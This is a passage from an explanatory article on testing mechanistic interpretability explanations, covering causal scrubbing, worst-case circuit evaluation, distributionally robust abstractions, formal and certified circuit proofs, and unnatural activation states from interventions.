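| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 in both of the last two columns, so the hypothesis recovers 100%, although the network ignores b completely.

Cancellation of this kind needs a network that makes mistakes, because perfect answers cannot improve, but the network can still do better than guessing. For example, a network might add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and always overshoot by 2. If we wrongly assume that the last number is irrelevant and draw it at random, the error stays at 2 half the time, falls to 0 a quarter of the time and rises to 4 a quarter of the time, so the average error is still 2.

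Comparing the network's answers before and after the replacement on each input exposes both mistakes. In the XOR example, the two answers differ half the time. Some researchers defend comparing averages because they sometimes want to explain average performance. Networks also contain interference that randomly shifts individual answers, and comparing input by input penalises an explanation for leaving out this noise. But a component that looks like noise on one set of inputs may matter on another.

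Another proposal is to judge a hypothesis by the worst experiment it permits. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at random, but a tester could pick the ones that do the most damage. In the XOR example, if we replace a only when b is 0, where the network is right, the average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If we pick the most damaging a for every input, it rises to 1. Under the correct hypothesis, that the network outputs a, every permitted replacement keeps a, so the error stays at 0.5. However, the worst experiment gives little idea of how wrong a hypothesis is, because a nearly complete explanation and a useless one can both fail it.

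### Searching published circuits for their worst inputs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which three published circuits behave least like the full model. The circuits were for the two-name task, the task with years and the Python documentation task. For each task, they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and formed all one million pairs. On each pair, they ran the circuit with resampled values on all connections outside it and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two are identical.

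| Circuit | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 5.15 | 5.12 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 3.66 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 2.07 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst pairs for the two-name circuit and the Python circuit are both 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. The circuit for years has a much shorter tail, with its worst pair 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

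The means are already far from zero, partly because the test is harder than the original. In the original data, a replacement prompt for the two-name task differed from the main prompt only in its names. Here it could also mention a different place and object, so the components outside the circuit carry more misleading information. That difference helps explain why Geng and colleagues found that the same circuit gives the model's answer 99% of the time. They also counted only the chosen answer, while the KL divergence measures every change in the model's probabilities.

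The particular inputs that failed are more useful than the maximum itself:

- For the two-name task, the worst prompts often involve a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that some components outside the circuit are dormant in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones. Their data contain only eight objects, so others may do as badly.
- For the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one replacement prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit then predicts "file" as the next parameter even though the main prompt doesn't contain it.
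- For years, the worst pairs combine a late year in the main prompt, such as 94, with an early one in the replacement, such as 01. Few completions are valid after 94 and nearly all are valid after 01, so a large divergence is what one would expect. Even on the ten worst pairs, the circuit's most likely answer is the same as the model's.

So the "file" result counts against the claim that the omitted connections don't matter, because they can evidently carry a wrong answer to the output. The years result is much milder, since the circuit only distributes its probability differently.

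### The worst distribution near the observed one

Someone who expects conditions to change may care more about a shift in the whole mix of inputs than about one bad input. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, learn an abstraction that does as well as possible under the worst distribution within a set distance of the observed one. They work with causal models in general. In one example, the detailed model uses six variables to simulate a lung cancer diagnosis, and the simpler model uses three.

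Each variable in these models is a function of its causes plus random noise, and the distribution of the noise is called the environment. A matrix T translates the detailed model's variables into the simpler model's. The objective is

$$\min_{T}\ \sup_{\rho\in B_\varepsilon(\hat\rho)}\ \mathbb E_{\iota\sim q}\big[e^{\rho,\iota}_{T}\big]$$

Here ι is an intervention drawn from a distribution q, and e measures how far apart two results are. One result comes from intervening on the detailed model and translating the outcome with T, and the other comes from making the matching intervention on the simpler model. The set B contains every environment ρ within Wasserstein distance ε of the observed environment ρ̂. This distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

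The training alternates between an adversary and the map:

1. Work out the noise values behind the observed samples.
2. Shift those values in the direction that raises the error, keeping the root-mean-square shift within ε.
3. Adjust T to lower the error on the shifted samples.
4. Repeat until T settles.

When the radius ε is 0, the objective is the average error in the observed environment. A larger ε makes the result more cautious because the map has to work in more environments, and in the limit it has to work in all of them. At every radius, the objective takes a maximum over environments but a mean over interventions, so an intervention that fails in every environment can still go unnoticed if q makes it rare.

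The choice of distance also matters. With the total variation distance and an all-or-nothing score, the worst distribution within ε moves a share ε of the probability from successes to failures. At ε = 0.05, a hypothesis with 90% accuracy drops to 85%, and one with 80% drops to 75%. Every imperfect hypothesis loses the same amount, so the ranking stays the same as under the mean. The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far probability moves, so a hypothesis loses more if its failures lie close to common cases.

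Felekis and colleagues also prove a limit on the worst error within the set. If Z is the mismatch on the observed samples, and r_ℓ and r_h are the largest total shifts allowed in the detailed and the simpler model, then

$$\text{worst error}\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\iota}\big[(\lVert Z_\iota\rVert+r_\ell\lVert T\rVert+r_h)^2\big].$$

The map can stretch a shift in the detailed model by at most a factor of its norm ‖T‖, and the guarantee then follows by the triangle inequality. A map that fits the observed data well but has a large norm therefore has a weak guarantee.

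The table compares ordinary training (ε = 0) with robust training. The paper's theorem gives one radius, based on the number of samples. The last column uses the radius that turned out best in each setting, which favors the method. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Test | ε = 0 | Radius from the theorem | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery manufacturing data, every test sample shifted | 320 | 297 | 268 |
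| Coloured digits, every test sample shifted | 22,201 | 215 | 48 |
| Lung cancer, linear model, some interventions matched wrongly | 306 | 459 | 304 |
| Lung cancer, linear model, test data from a non-linear version | 339 | 500 | 327 |
| Lung cancer, non-linear model, some interventions matched wrongly | 18.7 | 18.2 | 9.1 |

Robust training helps most on the coloured digits, although the comparison with ordinary training exaggerates the gain, since a simple least-squares method had an error of 471. The standard deviations on the battery data are around 150, so those differences are uncertain. In the linear lung cancer model, the theorem's radius does worse than no robustness when the modelling assumptions are wrong, and even the best radius hardly helps. On unshifted data, ordinary training was slightly better in the linear examples but not in the non-linear one.

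The method is still mostly theoretical for neural networks. It covers only linear maps, and it needs the causal graphs of both models and the matching between their interventions. The theorem's radius shrinks very slowly with more data, in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N samples and d variables. Halving it takes 64 times as many samples for six variables, and an infeasible 2^768 times as many for the 768 dimensions of a BERT activation vector.

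### Proofs over whole regions

Proving that no bad case exists takes a different technique. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that bounds a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. They make a copy of the network in which only the circuit is active, join it to the original, and have the software bound the difference between the two outputs. This lets them prove two kinds of statement about a circuit, each for a batch of three images of the same class:

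- *Robust to inputs*: for every image close to one of the three, with everything outside the circuit set to zero, the circuit's score for the right class differs from the full network's by at most a tolerance δ.
- *Robust to replacements*: for each of the three images, the same limit holds for all replacement values that some image in the region would produce.

"Close" means that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. To find a circuit, the researchers go through the components and remove each one if the guarantee provably still holds without it. They compare these circuits with those the same procedure finds when it checks only the three images. The table gives the results for robustness to inputs.

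| Network | Components | Ordinary circuits that are robust | Average size, ordinary → proved | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 19% | 12.6 → 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28% | 28.9 → 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 47% | 16.5 → 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 10% | 5.8 → 6.8 | 3 minutes |

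The proved circuits are robust in every case by construction, and they are about as small as the circuits found by the ordinary search, which took less than a second. For replacements, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust, depending on the network.

These percentages depend on the size of the region. On the digits, 46% of the ordinary circuits are robust when each pixel may change by 0.005, and none are when it may change by 0.05. The proved circuits grow from an average of 14.5 neurons to 28.8 of the 31, which is almost the entire network. A worst-case requirement over a large enough set can therefore rule out any simplification. The percentages also depend on the tolerance. When the circuit instead had to keep the right class ahead by at least half its original margin, 73% of the ordinary digit circuits passed.

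Adding components to a circuit can make it look worse under average scores. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit with both guarantees avoids this problem if two conditions hold. The region of replacement inputs must include the region of ordinary inputs, and any mixture of activations from two inputs must be one that some input in the region produces. Adding a component to the circuit then only fixes its activation at a value the proof already covers. Greedy search is also safe under these conditions, since no smaller part of the circuit it returns would be enough by itself. But real networks will rarely meet the second condition, because mixing activations from two inputs usually creates a state that no single input produces.

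The proofs are also limited to a small digit network, with 10,479 parameters against about 124 million in GPT-2 small. Each circuit's proof covers only inputs close to three images, so it is not evidence about digits in general. Verification is hard enough that 1% to 5% of the robustness checks ran out of time, and the reported percentages exclude those checks.

Larger networks are within reach if one proves less. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that the circuit doesn't depend on a few particular examples in the dataset. They delete each example with probability p, run an existing search method on the rest, and repeat this many times. A component counts as certified if more than a share τ of the runs agree on whether it belongs in the circuit. The method leaves out components on which the runs disagree. The certified decisions hold, with a stated confidence,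 for any dataset that differs by up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

added, removed or exchanged examples. The reason is that r edits can affect a run only if at least one of the edited examples survives the deletion, which has probability 1 − pʳ. The share of votes therefore changes by at most that much, and a share above τ stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 6 edits at that deletion rate.

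The certificate works with any search method, so Anani and colleagues could apply it to GPT-2 small and to image networks such as ResNet-101. They report circuits with up to 80% fewer components, and up to 56% higher accuracy on images unlike those in the original dataset. The certificate addresses the sampling concern that a slightly different dataset would give a different circuit, but it doesn't bound how badly the circuit can fail on a particular input or replacement.

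A third line of work proves lower bounds on a network's average accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. Running every input proves such a model's accuracy, but an explanation of how the weights work makes a shorter proof possible. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 random seeds. More faithful explanations gave tighter lower bounds, and shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding. Each proof guarantees a lower bound on the mean, so there is no sampling error and nobody has to choose a set of swaps. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors, small deviations with no pattern that a short proof could exploit.

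According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later studies obtained useful bounds for transformers trained on modular addition and other group operations, but the main bottleneck for larger models is that each proof must be written by hand. The paper explores whether a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, could provide the explanation needed to build a proof.

### When the worst swap creates an unnatural state

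A worst-case search looks for interventions that break the explanation, and these can include ones that put the network into a state no input would produce. A hypothesis that fails only in such states may still correctly describe how the network works on real inputs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) examines how often interventions produce such states and when this matters.

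They first prove that swapping single coordinates will produce states outside the natural range. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r in two dimensions, with a source at (r, 0) and a base at (0, r), measured from the centre. Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Some swap will leave any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Trying all the swaps will therefore produce states outside the natural range, and a search for the worst swap will tend to pick those states if they do damage.

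Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move activations from their natural distribution. One adds the difference between the average activations of two classes, another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third is Boundless DAS on the price task from the Alpaca study. Measured by the earth mover's distance, a type of Wasserstein distance, all three methods moved activations farther from the natural distribution than two natural samples are from each other. The researchers stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

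Whether a divergence matters depends on what later layers do with the unnatural state. They call a divergence harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which the activations moved, or if the activations move without crossing any decision boundary. For example, suppose the network uses only the sign of a variable v, and v is usually about 3 when another variable w is high and about 1 when w is low. Swapping v = 1 into a run where w is high creates an unnatural combination, but v is still positive, so the answer is the same.

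A pernicious divergence activates a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In their worked example, a layer has four inputs and three units with ReLU activations, meaning that negative values become zero:

$$\begin{aligned}u_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)\\ u_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5)\\ u_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "class A" if the three units sum to more than zero. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which give 0.25 through u₁ and 0.5 through u₂. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which give zero. So u₃ is zero on every natural input.

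The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs "class A" with a total of 0.5. All of the 0.5 comes from u₃, a route that the network never uses, but a researcher would conclude from the output that this direction carries the class. With the second class B vector, the answer also changes, but the signal goes through u₁, which the network does use. An ordinary swap can also activate u₃. Copying h₂ from the second class A vector into the first gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which raises u₃ to 1.

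Unnatural states can therefore inflate a score as well as lower it. They can also have effects that the test doesn't detect. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a signal from the context that can push the answer towards a third class. After the intervention, a signal between 0.75 and 1 is enough to do this, although it never is in natural states. In contexts with a signal below 0.75, the intervention looks safe. Detecting all such effects would require testing every possible context, which they consider infeasible.

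### Keeping swaps close to natural states

Their proposed remedy adds a term to the DAS training objective. For each swap, the term pulls the swapped activations towards the average of natural activations that have the variable values the swap is supposed to create. On the price task, a small weight on this term lowered the divergence without lowering IIA. A modified version of the term had the following effects on an artificial task with ten classes.

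| Training objective | Earth mover's distance from natural activations | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Match the algorithm's answers (ordinary DAS) | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Stay close to natural activations | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The two maps are indistinguishable by IIA. When the researchers fitted maps on one group of classes and tested them on another, the second objective gave better results. This supports the remedy, but only in a simple artificial setting with two meaningful dimensions.

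The term also penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence, since Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart. An average of natural activations may also not be natural itself. In the ReLU example, the average of the two class A vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which sets all three units to zero, so the network doesn't recognise it as class A. Grant and colleagues also suggest moving an altered state to the nearest point between natural ones, which in this example gives that same average.

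### Restrictions, percentiles and paired reports

If unnatural states make the worst case hard to interpret, researchers can exclude them, for example by allowing only swaps whose results lie about as close to natural activations as natural activations lie to each other. This would remove many failures that are irrelevant to real inputs, but it would also remove informative tests when two variables always go together in the data. If a and b are equal in every training input, only a swap that separates them can show which one the network uses, and every such swap creates a combination the network never saw in training. Researchers also have to set the restriction before they see the results, because otherwise they could excuse any failure by calling it unnatural.

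Another option is to report a high percentile. The maximum depends on how long one searches, whereas the 99th percentile is fixed by the chosen distribution, and a few strange swaps can't determine it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso work out how many samples an upper estimate requires. To be cautious, they estimate the 95th percentile with the value 96% of the way up the sorted sample, which is too low only if far more samples than expected fall below the true percentile.

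| Percentile to bound | Position in the sorted sample | Confidence | Independent samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 96% | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 99.5% | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 99.95% | 99.9% | 31,236 |

Their own million pairs come from only 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacements, so they count the pairs as 1,000 independent samples. This gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile and 93% for the 99th.

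Percentiles depend on the intervention distribution as much as the mean does, so a failure can move from the 99th percentile to the 90th if a researcher samples it more often. They are also nearly useless for all-or-nothing scores such as IIA, where the failure rate is more informative. If a hypothesis fails on 4% of swaps, the 95th percentile of its error is 0, and if it fails on 6%, the percentile is 1. Percentiles help only with graded comparisons such as the KL divergence.

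Reporting the mean and the worst case together seems the most useful of the three, provided that the report includes the worst inputs and how the researchers searched for them. The worst error found is only a lower limit on the true worst error, since a better search might find a larger one. A proof gives an upper limit, but so far only for small networks and small regions. The worst inputs also help to separate a gap in the explanation from an artefact of the test. Failures that share a feature, such as romantic objects, suggest a missing mechanism that researchers can test on new prompts. Reporting how far the worst swaps take the activations from their natural range would also help. A failure within that range is hard to dismiss as an artefact. If a swap goes far outside it, researchers can trace which units the swap activates and check whether any natural input activates them too.
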